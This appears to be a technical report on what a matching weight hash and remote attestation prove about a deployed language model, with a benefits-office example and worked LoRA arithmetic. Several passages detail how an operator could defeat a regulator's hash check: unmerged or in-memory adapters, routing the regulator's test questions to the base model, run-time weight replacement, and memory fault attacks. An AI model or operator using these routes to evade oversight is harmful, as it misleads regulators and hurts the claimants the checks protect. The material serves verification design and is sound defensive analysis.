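# Changing a model's behavior without changing its attested weights

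## Weights, hashes and attestation

A large language model is stored as files containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and the developer then releases or approves them. A cryptographic hash of the files is a short value that changes if any bit of them changes. Anyone who has the hash of an approved model can therefore check whether another copy is the same, and with the right hardware can do so remotely, without seeing the weights. This makes the hash attractive evidence for customers, auditors, regulators and states that want to know which model somebody else is running. But a model's behavior also depends on what its operator attaches to the weights and feeds into them at run time, which the hash doesn't cover.

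In a hypothetical case, a regulator tests a model that a benefits office plans to use, finds that it passes every disputed claim to a human caseworker, and records the hash of the weight files. Six months later the operator, the company that runs the service, reports the hash of the files on its live machines. The hashes match, but the live system has started to reject disputed claims without passing them to a caseworker. The operator had put a new standing instruction in front of each claimant's message, or perhaps loaded a small set of extra matrices alongside the approved ones. The approved weight files were unchanged, and the operator reported their hash truthfully.

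Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that developers often modify a model between the version that outside evaluators test and the version that customers get. Comparing hashes will expose a modification that changes the weights, but not one that leaves them unchanged. This raises the question of what a matching hash proves about the system people use, and what else the evidence must cover before a test result for one system can be applied to another with the same weights.

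### From weights to output

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network starts by looking up each token in a table of embeddings, which holds one vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. From there on, each position in the text has a running vector. Researchers call it the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it instead of replacing it. If h is the vector at one position when a layer begins, the layer computes

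h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. (The formulas skip some steps that rescale the vectors along the way.) Anything that enters the stream at one layer, from whatever source, can affect every layer after it.

Attention carries information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For position t it compares the query with the key at t and at every earlier position, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

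attention at t = Σ αₜᵢ vᵢ over all i ≤ t, where αₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d)

and d is the length of a key vector. Another matrix maps the mix back into the residual stream, and a real layer runs many of these operations side by side. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix.

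After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between steps, so the program keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them. A key and value in the cache have the same effect whether the network computed them from text or somebody wrote them there.

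All of this fits in one line:

P(next token) = F(W, c, e)

W is the weights. The context, c, is all the tokens the model conditions on: the operator's system prompt, any demonstrations or retrieved documents, the user's message and the output so far. The last term, e, is everything else, including extra matrices, added vectors, the serving code, the numerical format and the rule for picking a token.

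A weight hash fixes W but not the other two arguments. These have to vary to some extent, since a model whose output did not depend on c could not answer a question, and nobody proposes to fix the user's message in advance. The dispute is over the inference configuration, meaning everything other than the weights and the user's message that determines the output.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

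A cryptographic hash function H takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, returns 256 bits whether the input is one word or a terabyte of weights. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so different files with the same hash must exist. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find such a pair. For a sound 256-bit hash, generic search takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

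The difficulty of substituting a file depends on who is cheating. An operator who starts from someone else's approved file has to find a second file with the same hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A developer who prepares both files before submitting either has an easier task, because they can vary both until the hashes match. Collision resistance prevents this.

A hash is a number that anyone can copy. A digital signature ties a message to a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer also publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use it to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but the check doesn't show whether the message is true.

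A commitment lets a party fix a value now and reveal it later. A common construction publishes H(r ‖ m), the hash of a random string r joined to the secret m. Other people cannot work out m, and the party cannot later produce a different m that fits. A published weight hash is roughly a commitment without the r. It binds the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them, but anyone who has a candidate file can test whether it matches, which is convenient for checking an approved model.

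### How remote attestation works

The regulator in the invented case had to trust the operator to report the hash truthfully. The operator could have looked up the approved value and sent it while running something else, and its signature would have shown only that the message came from the operator. With remote attestation, the evidence comes from hardware instead.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes the arrangement for AI services. The model runs in a secure enclave, a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system's kernel cannot read and in which debugging tools do not work. The enclave can also produce a signed attestation of the code inside it. In outline, the process goes like this:

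1. Before deployment, somebody builds the enclave program, hashes it and gives the verifier the result as a reference value. If the build is reproducible, other parties can compile the same source code and confirm that they get the same program.
2. At launch, each stage of the startup hashes the next stage before handing over control to it, from the low-level boot code through the operating system to the serving program. Each such hash is a measurement. A security chip folds them one by one into a register, typically as new value = H(old value ‖ measurement), so that software which runs later cannot erase what ran earlier.
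3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old report.
4. The hardware puts the register values and the random number into a report, often with a public key that the enclave has just generated, and signs it with a private key rooted in the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware vendor's certificate and compares the measurements with the reference values. If everything agrees, it can act on the result, for instance by sending data that only this enclave can decrypt.

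Which party is the operator and which is a verifier depends on whose claim is being checked. When a cloud company serves a model to a bank, the cloud company is the operator and the bank is a verifier. The model's owner may also be a verifier, because it wants assurance that the cloud company cannot copy the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a key-management service does the comparison for the owner and releases the key to the encrypted weights only after a valid attestation.

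Attestation depends on trusting the hardware vendor, because a leaked signing key would let an attacker forge any report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies. They also consider the case of two rival states, where the verifier may distrust the company that designed the chip and therefore its reference values. As one option, they suggest that both sides generate the reference values together by emulating a compliant startup process inside protected hardware.

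Even if the hardware is sound, an attestation covers only what was measured, which may not include the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic enclave program that loads whatever model it receives, and they note that the same program may serve many different models. Its measurement is the same for all of them. To check the weights, a verifier also needs the measured program to hash the weight files as it loads them and add the hash to the signed report.

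The same reasoning applies to a system prompt or an extra matrix that the program reads after launch. The white paper discusses retrieved documents and cached prompts as private data to protect, which is reasonable because its purpose is confidentiality. A verifier may instead want to know what the operator gave the model.

### Proposals that would rely on such checks

Much of the interest in such checks comes from people thinking about AI rules that rivals would have to keep. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes verification as the problem of showing one actor that another is keeping to agreed rules, ideally while both keep their most important secrets. Its report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements and argues that their political feasibility can hinge on whether states can verify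 compliance. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) extends the argument about secrecy to companies. A hash suits this kind of verification well because it identifies a model without disclosing it. However, the proposals differ a good deal in what they would identify.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want hardware that runs only software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Such software is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The hardware enforces what they call a provable contract by checking compliance with the specification before it allows an action, whether the device is a GPU, a drone or a DNA synthesizer. "Meta-contracts" govern who may create or change the contracts. The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but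 a checker for the Metamath proof system takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write the program and the proof, and a simple trusted device could check them.

The device therefore checks a program together with its proof. Weights have little role in this scheme, because Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI tools would extract the algorithms that a network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code. In principle, this guarantees much more than a weight hash does. If the proof holds for every possible input, no standing instruction can break the proven property, whatever prompt the benefits office's operator writes. But the guarantee then depends on the specification, which humans would have to write with AI assistance, and on whether it covers the other data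 that the program loads. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that AI able to verify code on the necessary scale did not yet exist.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, called flexHEG, that would give weaker assurance than proof. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, auditable "guarantee processor" that sees the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys. The processor could sign records of what the chip did and combine them into a claim such as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train", without revealing the details. It could also block work that breaks a rule.

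For deployed models, the proposal covers more than the weights. Petrie and colleagues also list claims that the model in service is one that passed the required evaluations, that particular safeguards against misuse were in place, and that automated oversight ran alongside it. (Their "configuration verification" is a separate check of how the chips in a data center are connected.) The weakness is that a device can check a claim automatically only if someone can state it in precise technical terms, and they say this is likely to be hard for some notions of a "safe" model. A requirement such as "refers disputed claims to a caseworker" would need a good deal of work before a chip could check it.

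In *Part II* of the same series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out 25 design requirements, including access to the chip's workload data and readiness for large-scale use by 2027. They argue that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for verification alone, but that promises about future use require one that disables the chip if it is tampered with. They also explain secure boot, which lets a device run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and contrast this firmware with ordinary software, which an owner can easily modify or replace. Prompts, attached matrices and most serving code count as ordinary software here, so secure boot alone does not prevent changes to them, and the guarantee processor would have to observe them in operation.

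Scher and Thiergart come closest to a plain weight check, though their method also covers the model's code. One of their three policy goals is to confirm that a model under evaluation is the same as the one in deployment. An enclave would hash the code and weights, the chip would sign the result, and an inspector would compare the hashes from the two settings. In late 2024 they judged the method solved in principle and one to four years from use, but had doubts about whether existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. At the benefits office, this comparison would catch an altered serving program but miss a new standing instruction kept in a separate text file. Whether it caught the extra matrices would depend on how the inspectors defined "weights". Scher and Thiergart treat oversight at run time as a separate and harder goal that requires the verifier to know of every running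 copy of the model and confirm that the intended safeguards apply to each.

Baker and colleagues have the broadest scope of the reports on international agreements. They consider rules on models, data and code, and their definition of data explicitly includes a deployed system's prompts and outputs as well as its training material. A party that wants to prove compliance would declare what it ran, and its chips would sign certificates that a given output came from a specific model on specific inputs. Those inputs include the operator's standing instruction, so this evidence would cover it, unlike the evidence discussed so far. A verifier could then test the declared material for the required properties, such as a filter on certain requests.

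The report by Baker and colleagues, however, covers only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A short training run to produce an attachment would fall far below that threshold, even if the service that used the attachment did not. Under their scheme, the operator declares which memory locations hold the weights and which hold usage data, and trusted system software, or the verifier at a later stage, checks the declaration against the code and the data in motion. The operator would have to include any extra matrix or added vector in that declaration. Baker and colleagues say that identifying deliberately disguised weights and data is one of the open technical problems.

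## What a matching weight hash proves

Suppose a verifier has a reference hash r, computes H(f) for some file f and finds that the two agree. As long as the hash function is collision resistant, f is bit for bit the file from which r was first computed. But this is a guarantee about a file. To conclude that a particular model is answering people's questions, the verifier has to establish five more things:

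1. The reference value belongs to the model that the verifier has in mind.
2. The machine read these bytes when it loaded the model.
3. The bytes stayed the same in memory afterwards.
4. The machine used them to compute its answers.
5. It used nothing else that would change the answers.

The hash function provides none of this. At the benefits office, every item on the list held except the last, and that one failure was enough for the system to start rejecting disputed claims.

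### Getting the right reference value

If the operator supplies both the hash and the value to compare it with, a match shows only that the operator is consistent. Cohere, an AI company that sells attested deployments, makes the same point about measurements in general in its *Remote Attestation* documentation, which says that a fingerprint is meaningful only to someone who knows what it should be. The verifier can compute r for a public model by downloading the files, but for any other model it needs a reason to trust whoever supplies the value.

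Model signing can provide that reason. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that starts with a list of all the files in a model and their hashes. The publisher signs the whole list and puts the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used this format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. To confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA signed, a recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate.

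The verifier now depends on the signing key instead, which someone could steal or misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to reduce this risk. The signing tool obtains a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or a training job and valid just long enough to sign one model. It then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which the company can monitor for models that a rogue insider signed in its name.

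Without good evidence for the reference value, a perfect match may identify the wrong model, perhaps an older version or a copy that somebody altered before it was hashed. Signing addresses this well, but it establishes the files' origin when the recipient checks the signature, and the files can change later. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, says a check rules out tampering between signing and verification. It therefore recommends verifying a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it into memory.

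### From the disk into the machine

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in secure enclaves, considers even a check just before loading insufficient. It assumes that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, may be malicious and change the disk after the enclave has verified the signature. A measurement taken at launch doesn't help, because the weights load from the disk later. A measured program could hash the files before loading them, but unless it kept the whole model in protected memory in between, it would read the disk twice, and the host could supply different bytes the second time.

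Tinfoil's answer, published in February 2026, is a tool called Modelwrap. The launch attestation covers both a commitment to the weights and the kernel code that will check all data read from the disk against that commitment. The hardware signs its report before the weights load, but the report shows that the machine will reject any data from that disk that doesn't match the commitment.

The commitment is the root of a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For a 140 GB model, the tool divides the data into blocks of 4,096 bytes, which gives about 34 million blocks, and computes a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each. A block has room for 128 such hashes. The tool packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until a single block is left:

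| Level | Blocks of 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| Hashes of the level above | 2,087 |
| Hashes of the level above | 17 |
| Top block | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root, 32 bytes that commit to all 140 GB. The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.79% of the model's size. To check one block of data, the kernel hashes it, compares the result with the entry one level up, hashes the block that contains this entry, and continues to the root. This takes five hashes, whereas checking a single hash of the whole file would mean reading all 140 GB.

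A Linux kernel component called dm-verity checks the blocks whenever the serving program requests part of a weight file. It returns an error if any block fails, so the serving program needs no changes. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that the root hash must be trusted, because nothing beyond it establishes authenticity. Tinfoil supplies the root hash through the kernel command line, a string of settings that the kernel receives at startup and that is included in the enclave's measurement. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes an intermediate step, in which the command line contains the hash of a configuration file and that file contains the root hash. A verifier can therefore trace the signed measurement through the command line and configuration file to the root hash, and from there to every block of the weights.

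The verifier has to check the settings as well as the root hash. The Linux kernel documentation lists an option that logs a corrupted block but still allows the read, in which case a correct root hash would not protect the data. Another option checks each block only the first time the machine reads it, so it misses later changes to the disk while the system is running. A verifier can rule out both options only if the measurement covers them.

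In benchmarks on three models, Tinfoil found that the tree added about 0.8% to storage, which agrees with the calculation above. Loading a model from a fast drive took roughly 80% longer when every block had to be read from the disk. Preparing the disk image, which is done only once, took about four minutes for a 183 GB model and thirteen for a 554 GB model. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the check is practical for a server that loads a model once and then runs for days. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it adds no work when the model answers a question, but it also no longer protects the weights.

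### In memory and in use

Enclaves are supposed to keep the host out of a machine's memory, and some GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that extends this isolation to them. Tinfoil checks each GPU's attestation during startup and aborts if it fails. But the serving program runs inside the protected area and can write to the weights. *Weight Transfer* (vLLM, 2026), part of the documentation for a widely used open-source serving program, describes functions that replace some or all of a running model's weights. They exist for reinforcement learning, where a trainer updates the model after every step or batch of steps, and the documentation lists them among the requests a server can accept. The operator of such a server could load the approved files, pass every check on the disk, and replace the weights a minute later. To rule this out, the verifier has to confirm that the measured program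 and its settings leave these functions switched off.

An attacker can also change memory by provoking hardware faults. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported that flipped bits in GPU memory can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues caused errors on a workstation card that its error correction could not repair.

One remedy is to hash the weights on the GPU, where the model runs. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose this in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They observe that systems usually hash a model on the CPU, which can take several minutes for 100 GB, and then move it to the GPU, which gives an attacker a chance to change the weights after the check. Hashing on the GPU would also be fast enough to repeat. It works on current hardware, but linking it to a hardware attestation depends on Intel's TDX Connect,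 which they describe as not yet available.

A provider could load the approved model, leave its weights unchanged in memory, report their hash correctly, and still send customers' questions to a smaller, cheaper model. Attestation rules this out indirectly, because a verifier who has read the measured program's source code can conclude that the program computes its answers with the weights it hashed.

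*FlashProve-Next* (2026) explains that the alternatives have serious drawbacks for a customer of a closed model. A receipt signed by the provider comes from the party under suspicion. Re-running the computation works only for someone who has the weights, the full context and the random seed. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output follows from committed weights without revealing them, and it needs no trusted hardware. But in FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system that the paper cites, producing the proof takes around 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt on an ordinary server. FlashProve also proves the result for an integer-arithmetic version of the model, which can diverge from the model in service.

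So in practice the verifier mostly has to rely on the hardware, even though the suspect may own the machine. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which an attacker with physical access to the memory can extract the keys needed to forge attestations, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines that issue certificates, and the same reasoning applies to the machine that serves the model.

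The last item on the list, that the machine used nothing else, is the hardest to establish because it is a negative. The measured program would have to refuse every attachment or hash and report each one. Imamura points out a similar gap in ordinary software, where a library loaded at run time can change without changing the program's measurement. Spoczynski and Melara apply the point to models, where low-rank adapters and learned prefixes add parameters but leave the original weights alone, so a measurement has to cover both the base model and the additions and bind them to each other. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this for one adapter, hashing it together with the frozen base model at startup and using the combined digest in all later attestations. The "model" hash such a system reports is therefore not the hash of the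 base weights, and a verifier comparing the two would find a mismatch even if nothing was wrong.

### Equal hashes and equal behavior

Two systems can have different weight hashes and behave identically, or have the same weight hash and behave differently. A network small enough to work out by hand shows both. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two output scores, one for "refer" and one for "reject", and it picks the action with the higher score:

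scores = W₂ σ(W₁x)

Here σ replaces negative numbers with zero. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, let

W₁ = [1 1; 1 −1] and W₂ = [2 −1; 0 3]

For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden neurons have the values 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. The score for "refer" is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and the score for "reject" is 0·3 + 3·1 = 3, so the network refers the claim.

Now swap the two hidden neurons. This exchanges the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂:

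W₁′ = [1 −1; 1 1] and W₂′ = [−1 2; 3 0]

The hidden values are now 1 and 3, and the scores are −1·1 + 2·3 = 5 and 3·1 + 0·3 = 3, as before. The scores agree for every other input too. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons, then W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), because σ acts on each neuron separately and PᵀP cancels. But the file now holds its eight numbers in a different order, so it has a different hash. A layer with 10,000 hidden neurons has 10,000! possible orders, a number with more than 35,000 digits, and nearly all of them would give the file a hash of its own. (On real hardware the order of addition can affect rounding, so the outputs may differ slightly in the last digits.)

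The hash can change even when the network does not. According to CoSAI, model hubs offer the same model in several file formats, each with its own hash. The documentation of Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) says that the packaging tool runs with fixed software versions because the bytes it produces can otherwise depend on the versions installed. The tool also mixes a value derived from the model's name and revision into the hashes, so the same weights under another name get a different root hash.

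A mismatch shows that the files differ, but the model may still behave the same way. A regulator who treated every mismatch as a violation would raise a false alarm each time an operator converted a file. It makes more sense to ask the operator how the new file was made and, where possible, to repeat the conversion and compare the result with the operator's file.

For the opposite case, leave both original matrices alone and add a third one to W₂ at run time:

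Δ = [0 0; 1 0]

The hidden values are again 3 and 1, and the score for "refer" is still 5. But "reject" gets an extra 1·3 and rises from 3 to 6, so the network rejects the claim. If the operator keeps Δ in a separate file, as with an unmerged adapter, the files with W₁ and W₂ still have the approved hash. Quantization at load time, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, also changes the weights the network uses without changing the files.

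A matching hash that hides a change in behavior matters more for oversight than a harmless mismatch, because it gives the regulator no reason to look further. A harmless mismatch only takes some of the regulator's time.

### Identity, constancy and safety

People who ask for proof that a provider runs "the same model" may mean different things. A customer who pays for a particular open model is asking about identity, and needs a reference value that ties the hash to that model. A hospital that wants to know whether a service has changed since it was tested is asking about constancy, and needs hash readings from two different times but doesn't need to know which model it is. A regulator who wants to know whether the model refers disputed claims to a human is asking about behavior, which often means safety. The hash helps answer that question only when combined with a test.

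CoSAI separates claims in a similar way. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim describes how the model was made, and a property claim states something about the model, such as its benchmark score. A signature protects all of these claims from tampering and shows who made them, but CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a developer signs a false test score, the signature will still verify, and the best the recipient can do is stop trusting that developer. Imamura, drawing on a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, describes the digest of a program as an identifier rather than a semantic guarantee. The same is true of a digest of weights, and weights are harder to check because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

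A test result therefore supports a safety claim about a live service only if the service uses the tested weights and the result carries over from the test conditions to the conditions of use, the c and e in F(W, c, e). A hash that meets the requirements above can establish the first, but the second needs separate evidence.

### Weights that outsiders have not seen

Many of the most capable models are closed, so a verifier usually can't compute their reference values, but a hash is still useful. Tinfoil notes that people routinely report large differences in test results between providers, and sometimes over time at the same provider. Modelwrap also accepts private weights, so users can verify that they get the same model every time without seeing the weights. The regulator's comparison at the benefits office would also work for a closed model if the regulator could test it in a controlled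 setting. An inspector or court that gains access years later can check whether the files it receives are the ones that were in service.

Imamura proposes attaching test results to such a hash. A program with public source code runs inside an enclave, where it receives the secret weights and tests them, for example on their resistance to prompt injection (hostile text in the input that is meant to redirect the model). It then issues a signed certificate containing the weights' hash and the score. If this hash matches the one the live system attests, the customer learns that the weights in use achieved that score, and nothing else about them. So far the prototype has only audited Python scripts. A developer could also run many tests and show only the flattering certificates, so Imamura proposes that the recipient choose the test.

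But the hash of a secret file doesn't reveal what kind of model the file contains. A provider can claim that the weights belong to a very large network or that it trained them itself, and the hash will be consistent with the claim whether or not it is true. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that this problem persists even with a zero-knowledge proof of every answer, because a provider can commit to weights that have the declared size but do only the work of a much smaller model. The proof ties the answers only to the committed weights, not to any outside reference. A claim of original training is almost as hard to check. Comparing the hash with those of all public models would expose an exact copy but miss one with reordered hidden neurons.

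## Low-rank adapters attached to frozen weights

The matrix Δ that turned the small network from "refer" to "reject" is a simple case of a low-rank adapter, now the standard way to specialize a large language model without copying it. Whoever trains the adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, to go beside it. Where the layer used to compute Wx from its input x, it now computes

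Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands these to the size of the output. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that the method could cut the number of trained parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and perform as well as full fine-tuning or better.

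A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the matrix. The layer computes Ax first, then multiplies the result by B, so it never forms the full product BA. This adds about 0.78% to the arithmetic of multiplying by the original matrix.

Many implementations include a scale factor. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, writes the layer as Wx + (α/r)BAx, where α is a constant that the trainer chooses. A verifier who knows A and B but not α doesn't know how strongly the adapter affects the layer's output.

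### A two-by-two example

Let W be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The input (1, 0) stands for a disputed claim and (0, 1) for an application without a required document. The two outputs are again the scores for "refer" and "reject", so "refer" scores higher for the disputed claim and "reject" scores higher for the incomplete application.

A rank-1 adapter with B = (0, 2) as a column and A = (1, 0) as a row changes the layer's decision on the disputed claim. For that claim, Ax = 1 and BAx = (0, 2), so the output is (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), and the layer rejects the claim instead of referring it. For the incomplete application, Ax = 0 and the output is still (0, 1), so an inspector who tested only incomplete applications would not detect the change. With a scale factor of ¼, the output for the disputed claim would be (1, 0.5), and the layer would still refer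 it.

An operator can also merge the adapter by adding the product BA to W:

W + BA = [1 0; 0 1] + [0 0; 2 0] = [1 0; 2 1]

The merged matrix gives (1, 2) for the disputed claim and (0, 1) for the incomplete application, as before. The outputs match for every input, because (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx. But a file containing the merged matrix has a different hash, whereas keeping A and B in a second file leaves the approved hash valid, as with Δ.

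The operator can also merge the adapter into the weights in memory after loading the approved file. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) notes that the original LoRA paper proposed switching between adapters this way, by adding an adapter's matrix product to the weights and later subtracting it. A hash of the file does not detect this change, but the hash computed on the GPU that Spoczynski and Melara propose would.

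| Where the operator puts the adapter | Output for (1, 0) | Hash of the weight file | Hash of the weights in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | (1, 0) | matches | matches |
| Merged into the file | (1, 2) | differs | differs |
| Merged in memory after loading | (1, 2) | matches | differs |
| Unmerged, applied at run time | (1, 2) | matches | matches |

The check therefore detects a change only if the operator stored it in the weight file. A regulator who relied on the file hash would flag the operator who merged the adapter into the file and clear the operators who merged it in memory or kept it separate, although all three systems reject the same disputed claims.

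Merged and unmerged versions can differ slightly because of rounding. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) had to correct for such a mismatch when they generated text with merged weights but trained with the separate adapter. The difference can be larger if the base weights are stored in 8 or 4 bits. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) explain that merging then rounds each entry to a coarse grid, so an entry changes only if the update exceeds half a grid step.

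Suppose the grid in the example allows only whole numbers and B is (0, 0.4). The unmerged adapter gives the disputed claim a "reject" score of 0.4. When the adapter is merged, the entry rounds to zero, which erases the adapter's effect. The merged file is therefore identical to the approved one, with the same hash and the same behavior.

### Many adapters beside one base model

An operator may keep adapters unmerged to save storage rather than to deceive anyone. Merging suits a company with a single adapter, since the merged model is no larger or slower than the original. But a company with many adapters would need a full copy of the model for each if it merged them. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), unmerged storage takes up only the size of one base model plus the adapters. If the ratio of 0.78% held for a whole 16 GB model, 100 adapters would add about 12.5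 GB, while 100 merged copies would take up 1.6 TB.

Unmerged adapters also let customers share the largest part of the computation. Suppose 32 requests arrive together, each for a different adapter. The server computes Wx for all of them in one large multiplication, then computes BAx for each request with its own adapter and adds the results. Sheng and colleagues' system keeps all adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs, which let it serve thousands of adapters from one GPU. They estimated in 2023 that people had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters. *LoRA Land* (2024), a vendor's report, describes a public service that runs 25 specialized versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) also keeps adapters separate from the base weights, but on devices outside data centers.

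In the serving program vLLM, a request selects an adapter by naming it in the model field. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documentation, the server can process requests for the base model and for different adapters at the same time. The same weight hash applies to all the answers, including those from an adapter that the regulator has never tested. At the benefits office, the operator could send the regulator's test questions to the base model and the claimants' messages to an adapter without restarting the server.

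Adapters can also change while the server runs. If the operator allows it, vLLM will load a new adapter on request, or fetch an unfamiliar one the first time a client requests it. It can also replace an adapter with a new version under the same name. Like the weight-replacement functions, this is useful in reinforcement learning. The documentation warns that run-time loading is a security risk and should be used in production only in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The *LoRA Adapters* page for NVIDIA's Dynamo software describes similar functions, which load adapters from a local disk, cloud storage or the Hugging Face model hub without a restart. Because an adapter can change while keeping its name, the name in a log is weak evidence of what ran. The verifier needs a hash of the adapter that was loaded when the server produced the answer.

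An adapter's effect also depends on server settings. The operator of a vLLM server can restrict adapters to certain parts of the model, so the same adapter file may have different effects on two servers. The operator can also have the server apply an adapter automatically whenever a message contains audio. Some speech models, such as IBM's Granite Speech, come with an adapter meant for such messages. For these models, leaving the adapter out would change the approved system, and a hash of the base weights would not reveal that change either.

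The move to low-precision weights gives operators another reason to keep adapters separate, since merging may erase them. Until recently, separate adapters slowed models noticeably. Tran and Yu measured the delay that one rank-64 adapter added when a model with 8 billion parameters answered a single request. The delay was 16% with 16-bit base weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights, because lower precision sped up the base computation but not the adapter's. Their own software does most of the adapter's work while the GPU is still reading the base weights. On one type of GPU, this cut the adapter's time per layer from 53 to 12 microseconds, compared with about 120 for the base computation. Customers would therefore find it increasingly hard to detect an attached adapter from slower answers.

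### What an adapter of a given rank can represent

An adapter of rank r can turn a single matrix W into a target matrix T exactly when r is at least the rank of T − W, because the product BA must equal T − W. Rank therefore limits how the matrix can change, but it has little bearing on how many decisions change. In the two-by-two example, rank 1 is enough to swap the two scores for every input. With B = (−1, 1) and A = (1, −1), the sum W + BA is [0 1; 1 0], so the layer refers everything it used to reject, and vice versa. Doubling both scores changes no decisions but requires rank 2, because T − W is then the identity matrix.

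Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, extend this result to whole networks. They start with a frozen network of L layers, each with D neurons, and a target network of the same width with fewer layers, L*. They divide the frozen layers into blocks of M = L/L*, rounded down, and let each block imitate one layer of the target. Every layer has an adapter of rank R, so the adapters in one block can together change the product of its matrices by a matrix of rank up to RM. An exact match is therefore possible if

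R ≥ rank(Tᵢ − Pᵢ) / M for every block i

where Tᵢ is the target's matrix for layer i and Pᵢ is the product of the frozen matrices in the corresponding block. The rank on the right is never more than D, so R = D/M is always enough. A frozen network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons could match any target with four such layers using adapters of rank 512. It would give the same output as the target for every input within a bounded region.

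Zeng and Lee prove that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size are enough to make a transformer match any target transformer with the same number of layers. For an embedding size of 4,096, that rank is 2,048, and A and B together hold 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 numbers, as many as the matrix they modify. A target closer to the base model needs a lower rank.

The proofs assume that certain matrices are invertible, which is true of randomly drawn ones with probability 1. They also assume that the adapter can change the biases, the constants a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. The transformer result excludes skip connections, which add a layer's result to the residual stream, so it doesn't directly cover the models in use today.

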